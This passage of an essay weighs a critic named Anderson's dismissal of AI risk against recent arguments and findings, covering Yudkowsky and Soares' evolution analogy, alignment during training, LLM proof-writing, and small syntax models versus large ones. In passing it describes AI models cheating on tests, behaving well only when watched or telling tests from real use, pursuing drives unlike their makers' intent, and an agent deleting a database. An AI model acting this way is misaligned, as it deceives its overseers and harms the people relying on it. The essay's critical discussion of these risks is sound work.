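Anderson could accept all these results and still say that no machine has become malevolent by itself, if by "malevolent" she meant having a settled wish to do harm. But her claim would then be less relevant to safety, because developers need to know whether a model will do what it should, and a model can take a harmful shortcut without wishing to do harm. Human extinction would still require much more than hostile answers or cheating on tests, including the ability to defeat human resistance.

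This makes the paperclip maximizer look less dated. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), a trade-press article, argues that the example is worth taking seriously even if nobody expects actual paperclip maximizers, because capable systems already pursue badly specified objectives on a smaller scale. This is a good answer to Anderson's "totally irrelevant", although small failures are only weak evidence that a large one is coming. The article also asks how developers can tell a well-behaved model from one that has learned to behave well only when watched, and finds no fully satisfying answer. The question is especially pressing if Anderson is right about language models, because developers then have little besides behaviour to go on.

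### Grown rather than crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, updated their side's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from a fact Anderson had long insisted on, that nobody writes a modern AI line by line. Engineers set up a network and a training process that produces a mind whose workings they do not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI rather than crafting it, and conclude that its makers will find it hard to direct.

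Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. It gave them a taste for sweet food, because sugar supplied energy, but no wish to maximize descendants. People later invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would probably not have predicted diet drinks. Likewise, a company might train an AI to be helpful and get one that wants something else that went along with being helpful during training. With more power, the AI might find ways to get it that have no place for people. Soares discussed such "alien drives" in a 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*

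So pointing out that real AI has no hand-written utility function is no longer much of an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares can concede this and worry more, since a written goal could at least be inspected. But the analogy with evolution has weaknesses. AI developers can tell a model what they are training it for, test it and retrain it if it gets this wrong, none of which was possible in human evolution. Also, many people drink diet cola, which satisfies an evolved taste for sugar without supplying energy, and still love their children. The analogy is therefore better at showing that an AI's goals may differ from its makers' intentions than at showing that the difference would be fatal.

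The two sides differ most on what happens after a mistake. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that engineers can redesign an aeroplane after it crashes, but that nobody could redesign a superintelligent machine after it had killed everyone. Developers do get to practise on weaker systems first, but whether that is enough depends on how well the lessons carry over to stronger ones. They would carry over badly if a stronger model could distinguish tests from real use and behaved well only in tests.

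In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that companies align models only after the models have acquired their core abilities, which leaves the models "easily misaligned" and without deep-rooted values. They want developers to build alignment into training from the start. Anderson would probably approve of an AI that acquires its values as it learns. But Aydin and colleagues propose this because they think current methods work badly, and they call for reform of the whole training process, which suggests that they don't consider alignment a trivial problem.

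### Intuition that writes proofs

Anderson's sharp division between intuition and logic has also become harder to maintain. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 where no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The model came up with the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. Nautilus links such results to newer training in trial and error and in reasoning.

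Some language models also write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The model proposes a proof, and a conventional program checks every step by fixed rules. The model can guess freely because the checker rejects any step that does not follow.

Some of this fits Anderson's theory. She always held that reasoning rests on understanding, and developers first trained networks on text and then taught them to reason. Her polemics fit less well, because the most capable AI today is good at the explicit logic she associates with the twentieth century.

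It also weakens any argument that learned systems are safe because they do not reason toward goals. Companies now use language models as agents, which plan a task, act through other software, check the result and revise the plan. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that researchers have adequate ways to measure machine cognition. Quanta Magazine's interview with her, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, raises the question of whether a language model reasons like a human or just produces text that looks like reasoning. The answer matters for predicting where a model will fail, but it matters less once an agent carries out its plan, because deleting a database does the same damage whether or not the agent really reasoned about it.

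### Small models against large ones

The remaining claim from the podcast is that small syntax models outperform large language models. Whether they do depends on the task. Intel DevMesh's *Organic Learning*, an undated project page that matches Anderson's program and is probably by her, makes the boldest version of the claim. It predicts that the program will replace deep learning, the family of methods behind large language models, in every application that understands or generates human language. It also claims that the program learns 100 to 1,000 times faster, but gives no benchmark.

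Anderson was more careful later. In her biography she says that syntax is enough for most twentieth-century language tasks, such as classifying messages and filtering out spam, hate and advertisements. She also says that her system would still have a market if ChatGPT had not been so successful. She was adding GPT-style prediction to it as well.

Her case on cost is plausible. At roughly a million characters a second, her program could process ten million messages of 200 characters in about 33 minutes on one ordinary machine. A model doesn't need to be able to discuss Erdős to filter out advertisements for cheap watches. Filtering hate is less promising. "You people should go back to where you came from" and "You people should go back to where you parked" have nearly the same syntax, so a filter that looked only at syntax would have trouble telling which one is hateful.

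Agents built on large language models can do a broader range of work than Anderson's program. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Agents built on large language models succeed at some of these projects, while Anderson's program cannot attempt any of them, because it turns text into a list of numbers. A fairer test would give both kinds of system the same spam and compare their errors and electricity use, and Anderson's might well use less electricity.
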